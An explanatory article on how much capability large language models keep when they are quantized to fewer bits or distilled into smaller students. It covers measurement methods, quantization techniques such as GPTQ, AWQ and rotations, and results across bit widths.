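# How much capability quantized and distilled copies of large language models retain

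## What are quantized and distilled copies, and how is one compared with its original?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it learned in training is stored as numbers called weights, or parameters. A small model has about a billion of them, and the largest have a trillion or more. Anyone who has the weights and ordinary software to run them has a working copy of the model. Large models need a lot of memory and expensive hardware, so developers and users make reduced copies, mostly in one of two ways. Quantization keeps the same network but stores each weight with fewer bits. Distillation trains another network, usually a smaller one, on the original's output. Either kind of copy can be less capable than its original, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the test and on what is counted, so it helps to settle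 the measures before looking at results.

### Weights, bits and file size

A string of *b* bits can tell 2^*b* values apart. The usual reference format for a released model is BF16, which spends 16 bits (2 bytes) on each weight. The size of the file follows directly:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter and 1 TB at 8 bits. At 4 bits it takes up slightly more than 0.5 TB, because each 4-bit code is a whole number from 0 to 15 and the software needs a scale (the size of one step) to turn it back into a weight. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, used a common layout for their 4-bit copies of Meta's Llama models, in which 128 weights share one scale. If the scale takes 16 bits, it adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits to each weight, so the copy needs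 4.125 bits per parameter, or about 0.52 TB. Formats that also store an offset need a little more.

This saving let the largest model in that study, with 405 billion parameters, run on four data-centre GPUs (the processors that run such models) at 4 bits instead of 16 GPUs at 16 bits.

Some ways of shrinking a model don't reduce its quality. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) cites a method that packs 16-bit weights into about 11 bits each and restores them exactly. This is possible because part of each number takes only a fraction of its possible values. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits discards information by rounding the weights, so the exact weights can't be recovered from the copy alone.

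Shorthand such as W4A16 gives the number of bits used for each weight (W) and each activation (A). Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes text. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Only the number of bits per weight affects the file size.

A 16-bit version is not always the right reference, though. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that some developers already train with 8-bit weights, and that OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in a mixed format built around 4 bits. The 4-bit file is the original for such a model, so its low bit count is not evidence that anything was lost.

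### The same network rounded, or another network

A quantized copy has the same layers, connections and number of weights as its original, but each weight is a rounded version of the corresponding one in the original. Methods vary in how they limit the damage from rounding, and most work on the finished model with little or no further training. Comparing the copy with its original therefore measures how much of the original's ability is lost to rounding.

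The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, defines distillation as training a second model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other's knowledge and capabilities. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. Their numbers don't correspond the way a quantized copy's do with its original's. The student's training material varies, from finished text to the teacher's internal probabilities. Developers use distillation on their own models, for instance to make a small version that runs on a phone.

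The R1-Distill models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are a widely tested example of distillation. DeepSeek took existing networks from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The smallest takes up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A student model like this keeps what its base network had learned and gains from the teacher only what the training text contained. It can come close to the teacher in mathematics but remain far behind in a subject the text didn't cover.

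A quantized copy is the original network with its numbers rounded, and it loses some of the original's ability in the rounding. A distilled student is a different network that improves on its own starting ability by learning to behave like the original.

Some copies are both distilled and quantized. Kurtić and colleagues quantized six of the R1-Distill models, using the 16-bit student as the original in each comparison. A 4-bit copy that keeps 99% of the student's score may still score far below R1.

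### Drop, recovery and gap closed

Write *O* for the original's score on a test and *C* for the copy's, both in percent. The simplest measure is the absolute drop, *O* − *C*, in percentage points. Papers on quantization more often report recovery:

recovery = *C* ÷ *O*

On a multiple-choice test this ratio flatters the copy, because a model that knows nothing still scores something. With four options, blind guessing earns *g* = 25%. The corrected version measures both scores from that floor:

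corrected recovery = (*C* − *g*) ÷ (*O* − *g*)

Suppose the original scores 70, the copy scores 64, and guessing would score 25. Raw recovery is 64/70, or 91%. Corrected recovery is (64 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 87%, so the copy has lost about an eighth of the original's performance above guessing.

Published figures do not consistently correct for guessing. Kurtić and colleagues use rescaled scores, which subtract the score expected from guessing, for one of their two general test collections, and raw scores for their reasoning tests. When they cut the weights of their smallest R1-Distill model to 4 bits, its score on a hard four-choice science test fell from 35.4 to 33.2. It kept 94% of its raw score, but only 79% after correcting for guessing. The corrected ratio becomes unstable, however, when the original model scores barely above chance. On a version of the same science test, an 8-billion-parameter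 Llama model had a rescaled score of 3.7 and its 8-bit copy had 5.7, which would put recovery at 154%. It is implausible that rounding made the model about 50% better at science, and Kurtić and colleagues treat recovery on such tests as unreliable.

For a distilled student, recovery misses something else, namely what the student could do beforehand. Gap closed takes that into account. With *B* for the student's score before distillation, *S* for its score afterwards and *T* for the teacher's:

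gap closed = (*S* − *B*) ÷ (*T* − *B*)

If a student rises from 30 to 65 and its teacher scores 80, distillation has closed 35/50, or 70%, of the gap. Recovery is 65/80, or 81%, but it was already 38% before distillation. Recovery describes how capable the student now is relative to its teacher, while gap closed describes how much distillation contributed. Gap closed needs no correction for guessing, because every term is a difference between two scores and the guessing floor cancels out. It does need a reliable score for the student before distillation, and it is unstable when the student and teacher start close together.

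### Flips

All of these measures compare averages, and an average can stand still while the answers beneath it change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, gave the name *flips* to the answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the original and the copy. Let *b* be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, *c* the number that go from wrong to right, and *N* the number of questions. Then

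flips = (*b* + *c*) ÷ *N*  and  absolute drop = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*

Suppose the original answers 750 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the copy gets 70 of those wrong but 50 others right. The score falls by 2 points, from 75% to 73%, while 12% of the answers flip between right and wrong. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't count as flips. Including them would raise the figures Dutta and colleagues report for multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

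Six quantization schemes changed average accuracy by no more than 2% across seven tests, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations left nearly every answer unchanged.

Gains nearly balance losses, even though a four-choice question has three wrong options and only one right one, because the model is less sure of its answers when it is wrong. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin between the probabilities of the two leading options. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the knowledge test MMLU, that margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding affects the probabilities much like a small random change, so it mostly alters answers where the margin is narrow. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three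 chance, or slightly better, of becoming right.

Researchers disagree about whether flips indicate damage. Dutta and colleagues think they are a warning of it. On a test of open-ended conversation, the same 70-billion-parameter model fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23 on a ten-point scale, depending on the scheme, although its multiple-choice scores had hardly moved. Kübler and colleagues object that answers flip even without compression. When they reran an unchanged 16-bit model, then ran it again with other software and on other hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers flipped. Computers round the running total as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and a different machine may add in a different order. They also found two 8-bit variants of one model with flip rates of 8.7% and 9.0%, of which the first had lost nothing measurable and the second 0.8 points. Their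 objection seems right for questions of capability, because flips measure how different a copy is, and only the balance of *b* against *c* shows whether it is worse. Flips are the right measure for someone who needs the copy to answer exactly as the original did.

Researchers can also count flips token by token, as Felicio (2026) did in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* for 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the most likely next token changed was almost equal to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities), with a median ratio of 1.05. Helcig and colleagues subtract this distance from one to get an agreement rate. They call a copy "distribution-lossless" if agreement reaches 99%, and "task-lossless" if its test scores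 stay within the original's own variation between runs, about 1% in relative terms. The second standard requires far less precision than the first, and "lossless" in a paper or on a product page can mean either.

### The tests and their sampling error

Seven tests recur in work on reduced copies. The last column of the table gives the error to expect from the number of questions alone, for a model that answers 75% of them correctly in a single run.

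| Test | What it asks | Score from guessing | Questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Problems from a US mathematics competition for strong school pupils, each with a whole-number answer | about 0 | 30 a year | 7.9 |
| MATH-500 | A sample of competition mathematics problems, most of them easier than AIME | about 0 | 500 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | Word problems in primary-school arithmetic | about 0 | 1,319 | 1.2 |
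| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, four options | 25% | 198 | 3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, refreshed over time to stay ahead of training data; software runs the model's code | about 0 | varies by release | 1.9 at 500 problems |
| MMLU | Exam questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects, four options | 25% | about 14,000 | 0.4 |
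| WMDP | Background knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, four options | 25% | 3,668 | 0.7 |

The errors come from a textbook formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for language models. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For one run of AIME at 75%, that is √(0.75 × 0.25/30) = 0.079, or about 8 points. Pooling four years of exams (120 problems) halves the error to about 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so a single run of 30 problems gives a range of about 60% to 90%. If one treats the scores of a copy and its original as independent, the standard error of their difference is 11 points, and a drop would have to exceed 20 points before anyone could rule out chance.

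Measured variation is about as large as the formula predicts. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on the small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. They advise averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that even two separate sets of five runs can disagree.

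### Repeated answers and paired questions

Averaging over runs helps with only one of two kinds of noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the test happens to contain these questions and not others. With *K* answers to each question, the variance of the score is

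(data variance + prediction variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The reduction in this example can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

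Comparing the two models question by question, rather than by their averages, removes much of the remaining noise, because they take the same test and tend to find the same questions hard. Kübler and colleagues do this with a 1947 test by the statistician Quinn McNemar, which ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If the copy is as accurate as the original, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The copy that lost 70 answers and gained 50 scored 73%, against 75% for the original. Treated as separate averages, those scores have a joint error of 2.0 points, so the 2-point drop could easily be chance. Under McNemar's test, 70 or more losses in 120 changed answers would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which isn't proof but is a good reason to run more questions. On a collection of about 25,000 questions, the same method detected the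 0.8-point loss mentioned above with a false-alarm probability of about 2 in 100,000.

The two remedies work best together. According to Wang, a difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems, must reach 11 points to be significant without either remedy, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

Statistical tests cannot rule out a broken set-up. In experiments by Kübler and colleagues, one 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18%, while its original scored 57%. The gap was far too large to be noise. They attributed it to a bug in the software that ran the copy, because the same file did much better in another program. A very large reported loss is therefore worth checking again.

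### Why an easy test hides losses

The choice of test matters as much as the statistics. Kurtić and colleagues quantized the smallest R1-Distill model to 4-bit weights and collected 20 answers to each problem. On MATH-500, the score fell from 84.7 to 82.5, a recovery of 97%. On AIME 2024, which covers the same subject but is harder, the same copy's score fell from 30.1 to 24.6, a recovery of 82%. If the spreads reported beside the AIME scores are standard deviations between runs, as their size suggests, the 5.5-point drop is more than three times its sampling error, so the loss on these 30 problems is probably real. The size of the loss on other competition problems is much less certain, because repeated answers to the same 30 problems don't show how scores vary across different problems.

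Rounding changes answers that the model only narrowly preferred, and an easy test has few of these. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit scheme flipped 3–6% of answers on an easy test of physical common sense and 8–16% on MMLU. Kübler and colleagues had one model answer a 12,032-question successor to MMLU ten times with some randomness, and it got 5,604 of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these questions nearly halved the test but kept most of the flips that real compression caused. Questions that never flip add compute to a comparison without making it more informative, and those the model always gets right pull every recovery figure towards 100%.

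The ratio of the copy's score to the original's is misleading when both scores are close to 100%. If the original scores 98% and the copy scores 97%, recovery is 99%, but the copy makes 50% more errors. When scores are this high, comparing error rates or using a harder test is more informative.

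## How does quantization introduce error, and what makes the error large or small?

The simplest quantizer lays an evenly spaced grid over a set of weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. Let *w* be a weight, *b* the number of bits and *s* the scale, which is the distance between neighbouring grid points. Then

code = clip(round(*w* ÷ *s*), −*Q*, *Q*)

restored weight = *s* × code

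where *Q* = 2^(*b*−1) − 1. The usual choice for *s* is the largest absolute weight divided by *Q*, so that the largest weight lands exactly on the last grid point. Clipping keeps the codes within the range that *b* bits can express. With this choice of scale it changes nothing, but some methods deliberately pick a smaller scale, which cuts the largest weights short and gives all the others finer steps.

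### Six weights and an outlier

At 4 bits *Q* is 7, and at 3 bits it is 3. The table applies the formula to a row of six weights and to the same row with a seventh weight of 2.10 added.

| Original weight | 4 bits (step 0.06) | 3 bits (step 0.14) | 4 bits with outlier (step 0.30) | 3 bits with outlier (step 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.30 | 0 |
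| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.10 | – | – | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Average error on the first six | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.202 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 nearly triples the average error, but the outlier adds more error than the lost bit does. The outlier itself is stored exactly. However, including it spaces the grid points so widely that the other six weights share three of them at 4 bits, and five of the six round to zero at 3 bits.

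A short calculation gives the general rule. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step have a mean square of *s*²/12. Substituting the scale and dividing by the mean square of the weights themselves gives

noise ÷ signal ≈ *κ*² ÷ (3 × 4^*b*)

where *κ*, the crest factor, is the largest absolute value divided by the root mean square. Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the same relation in decibels in *INT v.s. FP* (2025). Each extra bit cuts the noise power to a quarter, and doubling the crest factor costs as much as losing one bit.

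This is why nearly all current methods give each small group of weights its own scale. If the outlier in the table falls into another group, the six small weights keep their step of 0.06. Chen and colleagues measured crest factors in the weights, activations and training gradients of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The median was 6.2 when one scale covered a whole channel (a full row or column of the matrix), 2.48 for blocks of 32 numbers and 2.16 for blocks of 16. At 4 bits, the formula gives noise of about 5%, 0.8% and 0.6% of the signal for those medians. Most of the gain comes from the first split, and each further split adds more scales to store. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in test scores for 3-bit copies of Qwen3 models, where the loss was limited with groups of 32 or 64 and obvious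 with groups of 1,024.

### GPTQ: correcting the weights that are still to come

Rounding to the nearest grid point keeps each weight as close as possible to its original. A layer of the network, however, multiplies its weights by incoming activations and adds up the products, and only the sum reaches the next layer. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore look for the quantized matrix *Ŵ* that minimizes the error in the layer's output,

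‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

where *W* is the original weight matrix and *X* holds the activations that reach the layer while the model, with its earlier parts already quantized, reads some sample text.

GPTQ rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate. For example, two weights from the table, 0.20 and 0.05, might have inputs that are equally large on average and have a correlation of 0.9. On the 3-bit grid with step 0.14, plain rounding lowers the weights to 0.14 and 0, and the two errors add up. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.14, a loss of 0.06. Since the second input nearly always moves with the first, the second weight can make up most of that loss, so GPTQ adds 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054 to it before rounding. This raises the second weight to 0.104, which rounds to 0.14. Although 0.14 is further than 0 from the original 0.05, the mean squared error of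 the output is 83% lower than with plain rounding.

With many weights, the correction after rounding weight *q* to *ŵ*_*q* is

change in remaining weights = −(*w*_*q* − *ŵ*_*q*) ÷ [*H*⁻¹]_*qq* × (*H*⁻¹)_:,*q*

Here *H* = 2*XX*ᵀ measures how strongly each pair of inputs moves together, and the last factor is column *q* of its inverse. An earlier method used the same correction but chose the rounding order separately for each row, which was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well. All rows can then share the same inverse matrices, and quantizing a model with 175 billion parameters takes about four hours on one GPU.

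"GPTQ: Accurate Post-Training Quantization for Generative Pre-trained Transformers" judged quantized copies mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts text better. OPT-175B, a large model that Meta released in 2022, had a perplexity of 8.34. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised it to 10.54, worse than the unquantized OPT model with 13 billion parameters. GPTQ, the method the paper introduced, raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68.

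Those figures used one scale for each row. Smaller groups helped GPTQ as well, especially at very low bit counts. With 2-bit codes, the perplexity of OPT-175B was 9.58 for groups of 128 and 8.94 for groups of 32. Including scales and offsets, the two versions take up about 2.2 and 2.6 bits per weight. The version with groups of 32 is close to a 3-bit file in both size and quality.

### AWQ: protecting the weights that meet large activations

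*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Rounding a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest weights at 16 bits barely improved perplexity, to 22.37, but keeping the 1% that receive the largest activations brought it down to 11.39. A rounding error matters in proportion to the input that multiplies it, so a weight's size is a poor guide to how precisely it needs to be stored.

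Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for hardware, and AWQ gets nearly the same benefit without doing so. It multiplies an important weight by a factor greater than one before rounding and divides the matching activation by the same factor. Without rounding, their product would be unchanged. With rounding, dividing the activation also divides the scaled weight's rounding error by that factor. In the example row at 3 bits, the weight 0.20 rounds to 0.14, an error of 0.06. Doubled, it becomes 0.40 and rounds to 0.42. Halving the input makes that equivalent to a weight of 0.21, an error of 0.01. The largest weight in the row is still 0.42, so the step stays the same and the other weights round as before.

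The scaling factor can't be too large, because the scaled weight would then become the new maximum in its group and widen the step between quantized values for the whole group. In the OPT experiment, a factor of 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92 and a factor of 4 gave 12.36, because the larger factor changed the step in 21% of cases. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to the channel's average activation size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and tests a range of powers to find the one that gives the smallest output error.

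With group scales, the choice between these methods matters much less at 4 bits than the OPT results suggest. Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5.47 for the unquantized Llama-2-7B. With 4-bit weights in groups of 128, it rose to 5.73 after plain rounding, 5.69 after GPTQ and 5.60 after AWQ. Neither GPTQ nor AWQ is consistently better on reasoning tests. *UNICOMP*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, found that AWQ kept more of the original's score on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (87% against 81%), while GPTQ kept more on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (99% against 95%).

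### What calibration data does

Calibration data is the sample text that supplies the activations. The quantizer uses it to determine which inputs are large and which vary together, and so which errors are worth avoiding. The model doesn't learn anything new from it. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from randomly collected web pages, about 260,000 tokens in all.

If the calibration sample is unrepresentative, the corrections are fitted to the wrong inputs. Lin and colleagues calibrated 3-bit copies on either medical abstracts or company emails and tested them on both. Calibrating on the wrong kind of text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ but only by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ. A likely reason is that GPTQ fits the full pattern of correlations between inputs, while AWQ uses little more than one average per channel. AWQ also did better with 16 calibration passages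 than GPTQ did with 192.

Web text may be poor calibration text for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while it solved arithmetic problems. Over the first 30 tokens of its reasoning, the activations varied about 20% more than when the model answered without reasoning. An early error can affect everything the model writes afterwards, so *CodeQuant2* adds early reasoning tokens from the original model to ordinary calibration text.

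### Why activations are harder, and how rotations help

GPTQ and AWQ leave activations at 16 bits. Rounding activations too lets the hardware multiply in low precision, but it introduces more error, for two reasons. A few activation channels have values far larger than the rest, and they stretch the grid as the outlier did in the table. Activations also differ with every input, so they have to be rounded while the model runs, usually with plain rounding, whereas a quantizer can spend hours on the weights beforehand. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) tested models with 4-bit weights and found that giving the activations 6 bits instead of 4 raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.74 points.

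One remedy is to shrink the large activation channels by dividing them by a constant and multiplying the matching weights by the same constant. AWQ uses the same rescaling, but to protect important weights. *DFRot* (2024) argues that this remedy only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights. When the outliers are very large, no constant makes both the activations and the weights easy to round.

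A rotation spreads outliers out instead. Let *R* be a rotation matrix, so that *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

*XW*ᵀ = (*XR*)(*WR*)ᵀ

and the layer gives the same output if both its inputs and its weights are rotated. Suppose four activations are 10, 1, −1 and 0. Multiplying them by a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +½ or −½, turns them into 5, 4, 6 and 5. The sum of squares is still 102, but the largest value has fallen from 10 to 6, and the quantizer no longer has to represent one huge value and three tiny ones on the same grid. In a vector of 4,096 activations, a single outlier adds only 1/64 of its size to each rotated value.

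*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) merges most of these rotations into the stored weights, so only a few have to be computed when the model runs. It then quantizes the weights with GPTQ and the activations with plain rounding. With 4 bits for weights, activations and the KV cache (the stored results for earlier tokens), Llama-2-70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its average score on a set of short-answer tasks. Those tasks are fairly easy, so the 99% is weak evidence of how well the model retains long reasoning.

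### Codebooks for very low bit counts

At 2 bits a uniform grid gives each weight only four possible values. Before 2024, according to Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues in *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (2024), someone with room for a 2-bit file did better to take a smaller model and store it at 3 or 4 bits. Their method, AQLM, stores weights in groups instead of one by one. Each group of *g* weights is a sum of *M* vectors, one from each of *M* codebooks (learned lists of 2^*B* vectors). The file records which vectors to add, so

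bits per weight = *M* × *B* ÷ *g*, plus the codebooks themselves

With two codebooks of 256 vectors each, AQLM stores a group of eight weights as two 8-bit indices, which uses 2 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2 bits per weight. This allows 256 × 256 = 65,536 different groups. Eight separate 2-bit weights allow the same number of combinations (4⁸), but those must lie on a regular grid, and many of them are far from most real groups of weights. AQLM can place its combinations close to the real groups.

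To learn the codebooks, AQLM first clusters the groups of weights and uses the cluster centres as the first codebook. It clusters the remaining errors to get the second. It then alternates between searching for better choices of vectors and adjusting the vectors themselves, measuring both against the same output error as GPTQ. Finally, it tunes several layers together. This process is slower than GPTQ, and its advantage is largest at 2 bits, where the uniform grid performs worst. A simpler kind of codebook keeps one code per weight but spaces the available values unevenly. Liu and colleagues use 8, 16 or 32 such values in each row, depending on how sensitive the matrix is.

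### Integers or 4-bit floating point

The grid doesn't have to be even. Recent processors from NVIDIA and AMD can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. As *CertiSum* (2026) sets out, such a number can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, with small gaps near zero and wide ones further out. There are two main formats built on these values:

| Format | Numbers per scale | Scale | Bits per weight |
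|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | 8 bits, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 8 bits with a fractional part, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix | 4.5 |

On the six weights from the first table, floating-point values with an ideal scale give an average error of 0.013, about the same as the integer grid's 0.012. With the outlier added, the error is 0.056 for floating point and 0.072 for integers, because floating point's finer steps near zero preserve more of the small weights. Chen and colleagues explain this through the crest factor, the ratio of a block's largest absolute value to its root mean square. They calculate that integers are more accurate than NVFP4 when the crest factor is below 2.39. It is 1.6 in the row without the outlier and 2.5 in the row with it. For MXFP4 the threshold is 2.04, and most of the 32-number blocks they measured are above it, so floating point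 is usually more accurate at 4 bits. At 8 bits the threshold is 7.55, and integers are usually more accurate.

The type of scale also affects the error. The ideal scale for the six weights is 0.07, but MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and the next one up is 0.125, which doubles the average error from 0.013 to 0.026. In the worst case, a power-of-two scale loses a full bit of precision. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its own format, attributes NVFP4's advantage to its smaller blocks and more precise scales. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* provides some independent support for that explanation. It reports that adding a scale for the whole matrix to MXFP4 did not close the gap with NVFP4, and generally lowered accuracy on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

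The effect of a remedy also depends on the number format. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that rotations improve MXFP4 but make NVFP4 worse under plain rounding. The formula from Chen and colleagues suggests that this is because NVFP4 stores the largest number in each block almost exactly. A block therefore has less error when that number makes up much of the total, and a rotation removes this benefit. With a version of GPTQ adapted to each format, large models kept up to 98–99% of their original accuracy in both formats.

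### What predicts the size of the loss

Several groups have tried to predict the damage from three quantities: the number of bits, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small models at 16 bits, quantized them with GPTQ, and fitted the rise in loss to

rise in loss = *C* × (*D*^*γ*₁ ÷ *N*^*γ*₂) × e^(−*P*/*γ*₃)

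where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters, *P* the number of bits per weight after quantization, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The two exponents *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ came out similar, so the loss depends mostly on *D*/*N*, the number of training tokens per parameter. Their explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, which makes disturbing the weights more costly. One consequence is surprising. Beyond a certain point, further training makes the quantized copy worse even as the original improves. Developers train far past the often-quoted optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter (Llama-3-8B had about 2,000), so the law would matter in practice. But the models behind this fit had only 30 to 220 million parameters.

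Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar view with larger models. They quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints (versions saved during training), mainly of the open Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens. Their fit is

rise in loss = 0.017 × *D*^0.525 ÷ (*N*^0.226 × *P*^5.50)

By this formula, doubling the training text increases the rise in loss from quantization by 44%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by 15%. The number of bits matters much more. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the rise in loss by nearly 5, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by another 9. Ouyang and colleagues predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

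If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, Kumar and colleagues' law predicts roughly the same loss from quantization, while Ouyang and colleagues' law predicts twice as much. The laws' constants also don't carry over well to other models. For Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, Ouyang and colleagues' law predicts a rise in loss of 0.14 at 4 bits, but the perplexities that Lin and colleagues measured for GPTQ correspond to a rise of 0.04. Part of the difference may be because Lin and colleagues quantized the weights in small groups.

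A model's quantization error may depend less on how much text it was trained on than on its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training so that the model settles. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) followed six open families of models through training, up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for around 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, its quantization error stayed nearly flat throughout that period, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In a controlled experiment, they trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The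 final quantization error was about the same each time.

They argue that the earlier studies confused the effect of the learning rate with that of the amount of training text, since successive checkpoints from one run differ in both. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, the error grew more slowly in one model and hardly at all in another. The objection also weakens Ouyang and colleagues' explanation that weights barely move late in training and so tolerate little disturbance, because a falling learning rate would also make the weights move less.

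This doesn't fully settle whether more training text increases quantization error. Ouyang and colleagues also fitted their formula to finished Llama and Qwen models, though those differ in much besides training text. The controlled experiments that found no effect were small, and the amount of text still made some difference with a more gradual schedule. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also found that error grew with the number of training tokens in models trained with simulated 4-bit rounding. For now, a small model trained on many tokens per parameter is worth testing carefully, but that ratio is a poor predictor of how much capability the model will lose.

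The effects of bits and size are better established, but they are only tendencies. When Frantar and colleagues quantized OPT to 4 bits, loss rose by 0.12 at 125 million parameters and by 0.004 at 175 billion. At 3 bits, however, perplexity rose from 9.34 to 14.16 in the 66-billion-parameter model, but only from 9.56 to 10.27 in the 30-billion-parameter model. Frantar and colleagues suspect the cause is a large share of dead units in the bigger model's early layers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that later training stages matter too. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, while a stage that added general reasoning skills greatly increased it. Averaging the weights of two versions gave a model that was more robust than either.

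## How much capability is left at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits?

At 8 bits, a language model keeps all the capability that current tests can measure. With 4-bit weights it usually keeps 94–99% of its score on difficult reasoning tests. At 3 bits it keeps 66–96%, and small models generally lose the most. Models labelled "2-bit" can still be useful, although one widely used kind averages about 3 bits per parameter. Models labelled "1-bit" sometimes score no better than guessing. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well as the weights usually loses more capability than rounding the weights alone, and the extra loss depends heavily on the method.

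The table below shows recovery, in percent, from three studies of post-training quantization. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested seven reasoning models at several bit widths. Kurtić and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 family on general tasks, and *CodeQuant2* covers small reasoning models with 4-bit weights and activations.

| Model | Parameters | Source | W8A8 | W4A16 | 3-bit weights, 16-bit activations | W4A4 |
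|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 99 | 97 | 66 | 79 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 101 | 98 | 89 | 84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 98 | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 100 | 99 | 96 | 97 |
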